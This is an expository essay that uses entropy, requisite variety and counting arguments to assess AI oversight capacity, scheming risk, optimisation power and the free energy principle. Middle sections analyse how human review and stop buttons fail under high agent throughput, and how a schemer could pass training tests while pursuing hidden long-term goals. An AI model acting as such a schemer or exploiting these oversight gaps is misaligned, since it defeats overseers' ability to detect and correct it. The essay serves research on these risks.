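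### From varied behaviour to failed oversight

The argument that people can't oversee AI because its behaviour is more varied than their responses therefore holds only if different behaviours require different responses. Many safety devices work because one response can deal with many different faults. A household fuse responds the same way to every fault that draws too much current, so nobody has to list the appliances that might cause one.

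Telukunta and colleagues' own evidence gives some reason to doubt the premise for AI agents. They collected 62 publicly documented failures and recorded the first layer of control that could have stopped each one. In 52 cases, that layer was a set of nine kinds of control on an individual agent, including spending caps, restricted permissions and automatic shutdown. Human oversight was the first such layer in only two cases, though it played some part in 43. Language models used written accounts to judge what would have happened, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. The results still suggest that a few broad controls could cover a wide range of failures.

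Telukunta and colleagues also predicted, incorrectly, that human supervision would be the weakest layer most often in a sample of 35 company deployments. Managing interactions between agents was weakest, or tied for weakest, in all 35, while supervision tied for weakest in only four. The scores came from public documents describing which controls a company has. Nobody measured the variety of the agents' behaviour, and Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that H(A) is hard to estimate in practice.

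### When stopping is not enough

The missing premise can still be nearly true. A stop button handles every failure only if "stopped" is an acceptable outcome. Stopping an agent that is drafting a report causes a short delay, but stopping one that is balancing a power grid could cause a blackout. When stopping could do that much harm, supervisors need narrower responses, such as cancelling a single payment or withdrawing access to one database, each of which suits only some failures.

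False alarms add to the cost. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are harmful and each would cause $5,000 of damage. A detector catches 9 of them but also flags 50 harmless actions. Stopping all 59 prevents $45,000 of damage. If each false stop costs $100, the company loses $5,000 on them and still saves $40,000. If each costs $1,000, the false stops cost $50,000, and the company would do better to ignore the detector. In Chin and colleagues' terms, a stop button that is too expensive to use adds to intrinsic variety but not to effective variety.

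Detection is difficult for another reason. A supervisor with two responses, allow and stop, still has to know when to use each. Twelve behaviours can be divided into safe and unsafe ones in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, so specifying the right division can take 12 bits. For a million behaviours, it can take a million bits. The variety of behaviours can therefore matter for the rule that chooses a response, even when it doesn't affect how many responses are needed. The rule can be much shorter if the harmful behaviours have something simple in common. "Block every payment above $500" is a short rule that covers countless payments, while "block every misleading email" requires someone to understand each email.

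Finally, the supervisor may not have time. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year will fail however powerful the heater is. They also describe how many small disturbances can together overwhelm a system, and how people can freeze and do nothing when they oversee a process too complex for them. If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute and a reviewer needs half a minute per action, checking everything takes 500 reviewers. An automatic filter that passes on 1% of the actions would reduce this to five, but the reviewers would never see the harmful actions that the filter misses.

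These replies give good reason to think that human oversight of fast agents in costly settings will often fail. But that conclusion depends on costs, detectors and speeds, which differ from one use to another and can't be determined by comparing varieties.

### Dewhurst's objection

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that the law is a "limited tautology" and not a general law. Dewhurst argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may overlook options when they design a controller. The clock supports this objection, because an engineer who believed that twelve disturbances always need twelve responses would build twelve movements and never think of a reset button. Dewhurst accepted that matching variety with variety is one strategy that can suit particular situations.

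All theorems follow from their premises, and some are still very useful. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* describes the law of requisite variety as a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences. When its premise holds, the law can show which part of an oversight scheme is the bottleneck before anyone builds the scheme.

If each of the 1,000 actions a minute in the earlier example has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, picking out exactly the harmful ones requires about 81 bits a minute, by the same calculation as for Shannon's noisy line. A reviewer who answers two yes-or-no questions a minute provides at most 2 bits, so forty reviewers provide at most 80. They therefore can't do the job without mistakes, even if they ask well-chosen questions about batches of actions. Training them to press the right button more reliably won't remove this limit. The company has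 to hire more reviewers, slow the agents down, accept some errors or add another source of information, such as an automatic filter. This conclusion is a tautology in Dewhurst's sense, but it is useful to a manager who had planned for forty reviewers.

### Measurements for a real oversight scheme

To use the law of requisite variety to make a prediction about a particular oversight scheme, testers would have to plant failures among an AI system's ordinary actions in a safe environment and measure several things.

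| Quantity | How testers could measure it |
|---|---|
| Acceptable outcomes | List them before the test, including how much lost work is tolerable |
| Failures that each response can handle | Try every response on every kind of planted failure |
| Information that supervisors use | Compute the mutual information between the planted failures and the supervisors' responses |
| Time available | Compare how long supervisors take with how soon the harm becomes irreversible |
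| Cost of a false stop | Stop harmless actions on purpose and record what is lost |

The second row drops the assumption that different behaviours need different responses and uses a table like the one for the clock instead. It also makes the result depend less on how testers label behaviour. If they split one kind of failure into two that the same responses can handle, the entropy of behaviour goes up, but the smallest number of responses that covers every failure stays the same.

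Suppose the trials show that supervisors have three responses, each of which can handle at most three of twelve kinds of failure. Together, the responses can handle at most nine kinds. If all twelve kinds are equally common and each failure gets one response, the supervisors should fail at least a quarter of the time in new trials, however skilled they are. A lower failure rate would mean that the table from the first trials was wrong or no longer applied.

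Testers would also have to separate variety from workload, since a heavy workload can cause mistakes by itself. They could keep the number of alerts per hour constant while increasing the number of different responses the failures require, and then do the reverse. If mistakes increased only with the number of alerts, the company could predict them just as well from a simple limit on how many alerts a supervisor can handle, without Ashby's law.

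## Check which possibilities an entropy is taken over

Splitting one survey answer or one kind of failure into two can raise an entropy even when nothing else has changed. Continuous quantities have no obvious list of possibilities to split. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides of up to one metre, and we know nothing else about them. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the tiles have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If all areas are equally likely, only a quarter do. These are two different base measures, and knowing nothing about the tiles is no reason to prefer either. The units also affect the result. With all side lengths equally likely, the integral version of Shannon's formula gives an entropy of zero nats in metres and 4.6 nats in centimetres. The KL divergence avoids this problem with units because a change of units affects both distributions equally and cancels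 out, but someone still has to choose the second distribution.

### How physicists choose the description

Physicists met the problem in the Gibbs paradox. A partition divides a box in two, with half a mole of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. If the gases are different, removing the partition raises the entropy by 5.76 joules per kelvin. If they are the same, the entropy doesn't change. The puzzle is that the increase is the same however slightly the gases differ.

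Jaynes, who treated statistical mechanics as a form of inference, discussed the paradox in a 1992 paper by imagining that argon comes in two varieties that nobody can yet tell apart. A chemist who mixes them calculates no change in entropy. Later, someone discovers a membrane that only one variety can pass through. An engineer with this membrane can get up to 1,730 joules of work out of the mixing at 300 kelvin, and calculates an entropy rise of 5.76 joules per kelvin. In Jaynes's view both are right, because entropy depends on the variables that an experimenter can control, and each figure gives the work available to someone with that equipment.

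Observation can therefore show that a description is inadequate. If the chemist watched the engineer at work without knowing about the membrane, the second law would appear to fail, and the chemist would learn that the description left something out. Anyone who takes the entropy of a set of outcomes, goals or minds needs a similar way to test the description they choose.

### Optimisation power in bits

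Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a process steers the world towards what it prefers. Take the outcome that the process achieved and find the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good. The optimisation power in bits is

−log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An outcome in the best thousandth scores about 10 bits, and an outcome in the best millionth scores about 20. Yudkowsky says that the calculation needs a preference ordering and a measure on the space of outcomes.

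Suppose one person sets two dice by hand, aiming for a high total, and gets 11. Another sets four coins, aiming for as many heads as possible, and gets four. The table shows their scores under two weightings.

| Result | Every arrangement weighted equally | Every total weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Two dice totalling 11 | 3 of 36, or 3.58 bits | 2 of 11, or 2.46 bits |
| Four heads | 1 of 16, or 4 bits | 1 of 5, or 2.32 bits |

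The person with the coins is the stronger optimiser if we weight arrangements equally, but the weaker one if we weight totals equally. This reversal can't happen within a single game, because a better outcome never scores fewer bits than a worse one, whatever the weights. The choice of weights matters when we compare different tasks or claim that a system exerts "many bits" of optimisation.

For dice and coins, we can settle the question by throwing them. Two dice total 11 or more about once in twelve throws, which supports the first column. Yudkowsky uses a similar baseline, the probabilities of the outcomes without any optimisation. This is harder to apply to an AI system that designs a bridge. The baseline could be a random heap of steel or the bridge that human engineers would have built, and the two would give very different scores. Yudkowsky notes that people usually start from human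 ability, so they give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them. He also concedes that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

Even with an agreed baseline, whether a high score is evidence of an optimiser depends on what an optimiser would have done. A reader pointed this out in response to Yudkowsky, who thought a high score was automatically evidence of one. If any optimiser at work would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there wasn't one, even though such a good outcome had only one chance in 1,024 of happening by luck.

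### Utility as the length of a description

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, goes further and rewrites expected utility theory in terms of information. A code designed for a probability distribution M describes an outcome x in −log₂ M(x) bits, so outcomes that are more likely under M have shorter descriptions. Wentworth defines optimising the world as changing it so that its average description under a fixed code gets shorter. For example, if the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a house and long ones to worlds that contain a pile of timber, building the house shortens the description.

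The next step turns any utility function u into such a code. For a finite list of outcomes and any positive number α, let

M(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over the list. The description of x then takes log₂ Z − αu(x) bits. Since Z and α are fixed, whoever makes the average description as short as possible also makes expected utility as large as possible. This is the Boltzmann distribution again, with −u as the energy.

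Finally, let p be the distribution of outcomes that a plan actually leads to. The average length of the description is

H(p) + D(p‖M)

where the second term is the waste from using a code designed for M. Wentworth concludes that maximising utility consists of reducing entropy and making the world look like M.

Suppose a family assigns a value of 0 to having no house, 1 to having a small house and 2 to having a large house. With α = 1, M gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

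| Plan | Expected utility | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from M (bits) | Average description (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly a small house | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Even chance of no house or a large one | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Outcomes distributed exactly as in M | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Certainly a large house | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The last column ranks the plans exactly as expected utility does, but the divergence alone does not. A plan that matches M perfectly has zero divergence, yet its expected utility is lower than that of a plan that makes a large house certain.

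The divergence gives the right ranking when the entropy is the same for every plan, and Wentworth shows how to arrange this by adding variables to the description. Suppose someone chooses between tossing a coin and rolling a die. If we record only the result of the chosen one, the entropy is 1 bit for the coin or 2.58 bits for the die. If both always happen and we record both results, the entropy is 3.58 bits whichever one the person chooses to use. The person's options and preferences are the same in both descriptions, so how much of the optimisation counts as "reducing entropy" depends on what we record.

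The target M depends on the list too. If somebody lists small houses in four colours separately, and the family doesn't care about colour, M's total probability for small houses rises from 29% to 62%, and its probability for large houses falls from 57% to 31%. The family still prefers a large house, and the ranking of plans by average length stays the same. But "the world that the family is steering towards" now probably contains a small house, whereas before it probably contained a large one.

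The recipe also fails if the list is infinite and Z has no finite value, as happens with someone who always wants more paperclips. In such cases, Wentworth suggests leaving M unnormalised and using only differences in length between outcomes.

### What the new form adds

One reader objected that the number of bits saved is a poor measure of how much a change matters or how hard it is to achieve. If the world has 2¹⁰⁰ states and someone likes three quarters of them, satisfying that person shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58. Wentworth considered this an advantage, because such a large target is easy to hit. But the reader replied that typing 100 chosen digits selects one possibility in 10¹⁰⁰, while becoming a trillionaire selects one in about 10¹² if we count possible fortunes in whole dollars. By this measure, typing the digits takes about eight times as many bits.

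The reader also imagined placing ten heavy rocks in a wall with a hundred holes. Filling the top row takes more work than filling the bottom row, but narrows the possibilities just as much. Wentworth answered that the work matters because the energy could have been used for something else, so the description should include those other uses. This repair is reasonable, but it again changes the list of possibilities to make the number of bits agree with a judgement reached without counting bits.

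A broader objection is that the recipe works for every utility function and therefore rules none out. A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a post from August 2024, pointed out that we can take any system, see what effects it has far away, and then choose a code that gives those effects short descriptions. Every system is therefore an optimiser under some code, so the recasting by itself predicts nothing.

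Wentworth replied in the discussion of that post that he uses utility maximisation mainly because "it makes it easy to illustrate various problems". Most of those problems would remain without it, but they would be harder to see. The table of houses gives this modest claim some support, since it makes it easy to see that imitating a target distribution differs from getting the best outcome.

He also argued that the theory does rule out some behaviour once we fix what the utility is about. In the toy theorem, an agent moves through a series of states and cares only about the final one. Suppose a player can enter a building by the front or the side door, and can reach prize room A or B from either. A player who always goes to A from the front and to B from the side can't be maximising any utility over the two rooms, unless the rooms are equally good. An observer could see this behaviour, so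 the claim that a player maximises such a utility can be tested.

But if the final state includes which door the player used, "room A by the front door" and "room B by the side door" are different outcomes, and the same behaviour is optimal for someone who likes both. So the theorem can contradict a claim about a system's goals only if whoever makes the claim says beforehand which differences between outcomes count. The choice could be limited by allowing only codes that a real machine could use. The lengths of a description on two general-purpose computers differ by at most the size of a program that translates between them. This helps when descriptions are much longer than the translator, but not in a game with two rooms.

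### Counting schemers

Some arguments about AI risk rely on counting possibilities, though they use no mathematical notation. Their premise is that most possible minds, or most goals consistent with the training data, are bad for people, and their conclusion is that training will probably produce one of those. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) applies a careful version of this argument to scheming, which means performing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later.

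A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, such as wanting the reward or wanting what its trainers want. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because whether it wants to build paperclips or prove theorems, it has a reason to behave well now so that it can act freely later. More goals therefore lead to good performance through scheming than without it, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless somebody explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than people, aware of its own situation and trained by the standard methods of the time on long, varied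 tasks.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion about image classifiers. A network trained to tell cats from dogs could label 1,000 new photographs in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, all compatible with perfect performance on the training photographs, and only one of them is entirely correct. If all were equally likely, the network would get about half the new photographs right. Trained networks do far better, so the functions that fit the training data are not all equally likely to result from training. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network has a separate place for a goal, which training could fill with any goal from a list. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

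Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that we should count programs, giving more weight to simpler ones, instead of counting all functions equally. If we write very long programs at random, functions with short programs turn up more often, because the rest of the long program can be anything. A program that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. This count correctly predicts that networks will generalise to new photographs, but it could still favour schemers if "pursue some long-term goal" is simpler to specify than "do what the trainers intended".

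The photographs also differ from scheming in what a test can reveal. Developers can detect a network that has merely memorised its training data because it fails on new examples, but a schemer passes the same tests as an honest model for as long as passing serves its goal. The success of neural networks on new data is therefore strong evidence against counting all functions equally, but weak evidence about whether training will produce an honest model or a schemer that passes the same tests.

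Much of the remaining disagreement is about the base measure. Carlsmith's looser version doesn't specify one, which makes it harder to refute but also means that "many ways" can't be turned into a probability without further argument. Anyone defending either 25% or 0.1% has to explain how much weight training gives to each kind of model.

### Which way simplicity pushes

A forum post about free energy and misalignment tried to express the views of both pessimists and optimists in one formula. In the post, an "entropic" force pulls training towards random minds from a vast space of possibilities, and an "energetic" force pulls it towards minds that behave as the trainers want. Pessimists expect the entropic force to be stronger, while optimists expect the energetic force to be stronger.

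The picture has an exact version if training draws networks from a Boltzmann distribution, with the training loss, a measure of how badly a network fits the data, as the energy. Let V be the share of all networks that belong to some class, under a chosen base measure, and suppose they all have the same total loss L. At T = 1, the probability that training produces a member of the class is proportional to

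V e^(−L)

Taking the negative logarithm gives L − ln V, an energy minus an entropy. For example, suppose misaligned networks take up a million times as much of the space as aligned ones, but fit each training example worse by 0.01 nats. Their larger share lowers L − ln V by ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats, so the two kinds are equally likely after about 1,380 examples, and the aligned ones are more likely after that.

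But a schemer fits the training data as well as an honest model does, so their losses are equal and the energetic term cancels. The odds then depend only on the ratio of the two shares, and more data of the same kind does not change them. The formula makes this clearer than the prose did, but it does not give the ratio or show which share is larger.

Several readers of the post reached a similar conclusion. One said the real question is whether a preference for simple or general solutions pushes towards human values or away from them, and that nobody needs free energy to ask it. Readers disagreed about the answer. A more general system might find more ways to exploit a badly chosen objective, such as starting a war to raise the value of its shares, while a less general one might memorise how to behave in familiar situations and go wrong in new ones. Another reader thought simplicity has practically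 no effect either way.

Other readers rejected the picture of random selection. One argued that even if training were completely deterministic, people would still not know which training methods lead to which goals, and that the draw looks random only because of this ignorance. Another worried more about training signals that consistently reward the wrong thing, as when a trading program learns to manipulate the market because its only objective is profit. In that case the energetic force itself pulls in the wrong direction. The post's author granted that the terminology had probably confused people, but denied that it was a metaphor and still hoped for a numerical trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, similar to Watanabe's free energy formula.

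### Measuring the space around a trained network

A researcher can replace part of the imagined count with a measurement. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how much of the space of possible weights (a network's adjustable numbers) produces networks that behave like one particular trained network.

The method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Repeating this in many directions gives a set of distances r. In a space with n weights, volume grows as rⁿ, so the average of rⁿ gives the volume of the region reachable in a straight line from the trained weights without crossing the threshold.

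The volume of a region of weights depends on the base measure. In one test on images of handwritten digits, some pixels were never used in the images that Scherlis and Belrose checked. The weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the outputs, so the region had infinite volume under a uniform measure. Scherlis and Belrose therefore also use the Gaussian distribution from which programmers draw the initial weights. The volume then becomes the probability of drawing such a network before training starts. This choice has a justification that a uniform measure over all imaginable minds lacks, because a real training procedure uses the distribution.

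For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, but storing a weight at the usual precision takes only 32. Either the estimate is far too low, or training has moved many weights to values that the initial distribution almost never produces, or both.

The estimate is probably too low. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts about 10^4,300 times as much in the average, so a sample of a few thousand directions will almost certainly miss those that contribute most. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by using records from training to sample more often from directions in which the outputs change slowly. They show that large overestimates are extremely unlikely, so a higher estimate is a better one, but they don't know how close their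 best estimates are to the true value.

The figure also depends on the threshold for counting behaviour as similar. For Pythia, the volume is roughly proportional to the threshold raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats would therefore add about 31 million zeros to the 360 million.

Comparisons between networks are more informative than the totals. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each, and "poisoned" one of them by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The two networks behaved alike on the ordinary training images, where both did well, but the poisoned one did worse on new images. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until the order reversed after about 30,000 steps. By the end it had the smaller volume, even when they measured volume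 using only the ordinary training images.

This result fits the "volume hypothesis", that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up more of the space and training finds regions roughly in proportion to their size. Scherlis and Belrose think its strictest form is probably false for real networks. The odds that training ends in one region rather than another equal the ratio of their volumes times a second ratio comparing how strongly training concentrates on each region. They measured volumes but not this second ratio.

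Like a schemer, the poisoned network performs well in training and behaves badly elsewhere, so its smaller volume is mild evidence that hidden bad behaviour takes extra information to specify. But the counting argument is about the total volume of all schemers, and Scherlis and Belrose measured the region around one network at a time. If the region around each schemer were a thousand times smaller than the region around an honest model, but there were a million times as many of them, schemers would still take up a thousand times as much of the space. To estimate the totals, researchers would also need to know how many separate regions of each kind there are.

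## Check what could contradict the free energy principle

A claim can have well-defined symbols, a valid proof and an agreed list of possibilities, and still be compatible with anything that might happen. Critics often say this of the free energy principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain, and later extended it to living things and to almost anything that keeps its form for a while. He concludes that every such thing behaves as if it were making statistical inferences about its surroundings.

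### The argument in steps

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, present the argument as a chain of steps. It starts with a system that changes partly by fixed rules and partly at random, and that has a steady state. In a steady state, the system keeps changing, but the share of time it spends in each condition becomes constant. A bacterium's temperature and chemistry, for example, stay within a certain range as long as it has food. Millidge and colleagues take the steady state as an axiom and don't ask how a system reaches it.

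The next step separates the system from its surroundings. Let x be the internal states of the bacterium, y the states outside it, and b the states of its boundary, such as its receptors and the motors it swims with. The boundary is a Markov blanket if, for anyone who knows b, learning x gives no further information about y:

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b)

At a steady state, the non-random part of the motion has two components. One pushes the system towards more probable states, which offsets the scatter from the noise. The other, the solenoidal flow, circulates the system among equally probable states. The surprise of a boundary state b is −ln p(b), so moving towards more probable boundary states lowers surprise.

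Finally, each boundary state has a most likely internal state and a distribution of external states that go with it. Friston pairs these up, so that each internal state stands for a distribution q over what is outside. The variational free energy is

F = −ln p(b) + D(q‖p(y|b))

This is the Bayesian form of the free energy identity, with the boundary state as the data. The surprise term measures how unusual the boundary state is for this system. The divergence term measures how far q is from the posterior, the real distribution of external states given the boundary state.

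Suppose sugar is plentiful around a bacterium 75% of the time. A receptor is active 80% of the time when sugar is plentiful and 20% of the time when it is scarce, so it is active 65% of the time overall. Then the bacterium drifts out of a sugar-rich patch, and the receptor switches off before the bacterium's internal chemistry has changed.

| Moment | Receptor | Chance of plentiful sugar under q | Surprise (nats) | Divergence (nats) | Free energy (nats) |
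|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after drifting out | off | 92% | 1.05 | 0.55 | 1.60 |
| After the internal state adjusts | off | 43% | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| After swimming back | on | 92% | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

Changing the internal state can lower only the divergence, and this corresponds to perception. Swimming can lower the surprise, because it changes the state of the boundary. Friston claims that internal states and actions change as if they minimised F, and so as if the bacterium inferred where the sugar was and acted to stay in its usual conditions.

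Those conditions are just the ones that are common in the steady state. If the bacterium spent most of its life starving, an active receptor would be the surprising state. Low free energy is therefore not evidence that a system is healthy or safe.

### The principle, the method and a hypothesis about brains

People use the name "free energy principle" loosely, for ideas that evidence bears on in different ways.

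| Idea | Content | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy principle | People can describe any system with a steady state and a Markov blanket as if it minimised free energy | A mistake in the derivation, or proof that few systems meet its conditions |
| Active inference | A method for building model agents that choose actions expected to keep free energy low | Worse results than other methods on the same task |
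| Predictive coding | Higher areas of the cortex send predictions down, and lower areas send back errors | Recordings from the brain that lack the expected error signals |

In active inference, a modeller writes a probability model of the agent's surroundings and gives high probability to the observations the agent should seek. The agent then picks actions that should bring about those observations or reduce its uncertainty. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) recommends the method for robots that have to keep working when time and battery power run short, but offers no benchmark comparisons with existing methods. An engineer could make those comparisons without deciding whether bacteria perform inference.

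Hypotheses such as predictive coding could be true even if the free energy principle failed. But *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) points out that these hypotheses draw much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from the principle's mathematics, so it matters whether the mathematics is right.

### Gaps in the derivation

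In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found a counterexample to the central lemma in the original mathematical version of the argument. They also showed that several steps hold only under assumptions that Friston hadn't stated. Whenever the lemma does hold, q equals the posterior, so the divergence is zero and the free energy equals the surprise. This leaves no inference for the system to do. They did not rule out that later versions might succeed, and their critique doesn't affect active inference as a modelling method.

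They also found that different papers define the Markov blanket in ways that don't imply each other. One definition concerns influence: nothing inside acts directly on anything outside, or the reverse. The other is the statistical definition given above. Suppose a radiator in the wall between two rooms heats both, and no heat passes directly between them. If the radiator was hot an hour ago and is cold now, both rooms are still warm. Someone who knows only that the radiator is cold can then learn about one room by measuring the other. So the radiator meets the definition based on influence but not the statistical one.

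The size of the failure depends on the strength of the coupling. In one linear model, the radiator and both rooms have equal noise and equal response times, and the radiator affects each room as strongly as the room's own tendency to return to its average. Given the radiator's present temperature, the two rooms' temperatures still have a correlation of 0.2. With a coupling a tenth as strong, the correlation falls to 0.0025.

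Aguilera and colleagues worked through the whole derivation for weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest ones in which an agent and its environment can affect each other. With weak coupling the blanket held approximately, but it held exactly only for special arrangements or combinations of parameters. The derivation also requires that solenoidal flow doesn't link the inside, the boundary and the outside. In these systems, this condition holds only if the parts affect each other symmetrically. Living things depend on asymmetric effects, such as an eye responding to a lamp without making the lamp brighter.

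Their other objection is that the derivation yields the average motion over all the occasions when the boundary is in a given state, but some papers had treated this as a description of how the system's most likely state changes over time. For example, a pendulum's average velocity over all the moments when it hangs straight down is zero, because it passes leftwards as often as rightwards. Yet it is moving at its fastest at each of those moments, and anyone who saw where it was just before knows which way it is going.

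Aguilera and colleagues compared the two quantities in systems that satisfied the symmetry condition. To a first approximation, the formula gave no motion, although the most likely external state did move. With weak coupling, the two agreed only if there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. Friston and others have since proposed that the inference happens only on average. Aguilera and colleagues liken this to the statement that organisms on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, from which a biologist can predict little about what one animal will do next.

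### What the defenders concede

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that these results are accurate. They trace the confusion about averages to unfortunate notation in an earlier paper, and deny that the principle ever needed the stronger reading. They add that the principle leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, grants that the version based on steady states does not suit certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time restores the principle's explanatory power.

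Paths do solve the radiator problem, because given the radiator's entire history, the temperature of one room carries no information about the temperature of the other. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) define blankets over paths for this reason. They concede that a system whose parts interact only through a boundary doesn't generally have a blanket at its steady state.

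Beck and Ramstead also built an algorithm that looks for blankets in data. It labels each observed element as inside, boundary or environment, lets the labels change over time, and favours divisions that give simple rules of motion. It labelled the parts correctly in four simulations. One was a burning fuse, where the boundary consists of different pieces of cord as the flame moves along. Critics had doubted that flames could have blankets. The algorithm could have failed this test, so it has testable content, but a failure would have counted against the algorithm and not the principle. Beck and Ramstead say that a blanket indicates only one possible way of dividing a system in two.

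Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, answers the charge that the free energy principle applies to few systems by citing a proof that the probability of finding an approximate, or "soft", Markov blanket between two parts of a system approaches 1 as the system gets larger. This widens the principle's scope but makes finding a blanket less informative. If nearly every large system has one, finding one around a language model doesn't distinguish it as an agent.

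### Blankets in a model and in the world

Suppose a statistician models a shopper who knocks on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. Ripeness affects the sound, and the sound affects whether the shopper buys, so in this model the sound is a Markov blanket between ripeness and the purchase. If the statistician then adds the melon's colour, which the shopper can see, the sound alone is no longer a blanket, although nothing about the melon or the shopper has changed.

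*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) calls a blanket of this kind a "Pearl blanket", after Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept in statistics. It uses "Friston blanket" for a real boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane. Writers have used blankets to argue about where minds end and to support the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth as a self-regulating whole. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the mathematics of a statistical model can't establish such conclusions without further premises about reality.

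In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) deny that they have confused a map with the territory. They see the principle as a scientist's model of things that themselves behave as if they modelled their surroundings. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) argue that the sharp distinction overlooks a range of positions in between.

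The reply by Ramstead and colleagues defends the principle as a modelling tool. But if a Markov blanket is part of one scientist's description of a system, another scientist can draw a different blanket for the same system. We can't then use the mathematics to decide whether a person's phone is part of their mind.

### The comparison with least action

Ramstead and colleagues accept that the core of the free energy principle is a truism in mathematical form. Gomez-Marin, in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, worries that a theory meant to cover everything may not explain anything in practice. De Vries and others liken the principle to that of least action, which physicists value even though no single experiment could refute it.

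According to that principle, an object moves so that its action is stationary, which means that tiny changes to the path don't alter it. The action is the sum over time of a quantity called the Lagrangian. For a stone of mass m at height h with speed v, the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

L = ½mv² − mgh

Stationary action requires that d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂h. The left side is mass times acceleration and the right side is −mg, so the stone accelerates downwards at g and takes about one second to fall five metres. If it took two seconds, physicists would conclude that they had the wrong Lagrangian and keep the principle of stationary action.

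The free energy principle also yields equations once somebody supplies a model. Suppose a man expects a parcel to weigh 2 kg, with a variance of 4, and his hands give him a reading of 5 kg, with a variance of 1. If θ is his best estimate, the free energy is, apart from constants,

F = (θ − 2)²/8 + (5 − θ)²/2

which is lowest at 4.4 kg. This one estimate can't test the model, because any answer between 2 and 5 kg would fit some variance for his expectation. But if that variance stays at 4, a parcel that feels like 8 kg should lead to an estimate of 6.8 kg, and a clearly different answer would count against the model. A modeller who chose a new variance after each parcel would never be wrong.

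Bayes' rule gives the same 6.8 kg without the free energy principle. This alone doesn't make the principle useless, since physicists can also calculate the stone's fall from Newton's second law without using action. The principle of least action is useful because it leads to results that hold for whole classes of Lagrangians. For example, energy is conserved if the Lagrangian doesn't change with time. Physicists also use the same law of gravity for stones, tides and planets, so they soon notice if the law is wrong.

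A principle can therefore be impossible to refute and still have content, if it has consequences, across many models, that nobody assumed at the start. The claim about inference was supposed to be such a consequence. After the concessions about averages and steady states, it is much less clear what that claim implies about any particular system.

### Experiments on cultured neurons

Experimenters can test a specific model built with the principle. Isomura and colleagues did this in 2023 with rat cortical neurons growing on an array of electrodes. Random mixtures of two hidden signals determined which electrodes stimulated the culture. Over many sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one hidden signal and some to the other. From early recordings, the researchers worked out a probability model whose free energy the network would be minimising, and used it to predict how the neurons'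 responses and connections would develop. The predictions agreed well with the later recordings. Drugs that raised or lowered the network's activity disrupted this specialisation, as changes to the prior probabilities would in the model.

A good fit to the early recordings would have meant little, because the model was built to match them. The later predictions could have failed, but failure would have counted against this model of these neurons, not necessarily against the free energy principle. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that applying the principle always involves committing to a particular theory of how cells carry out the inference.

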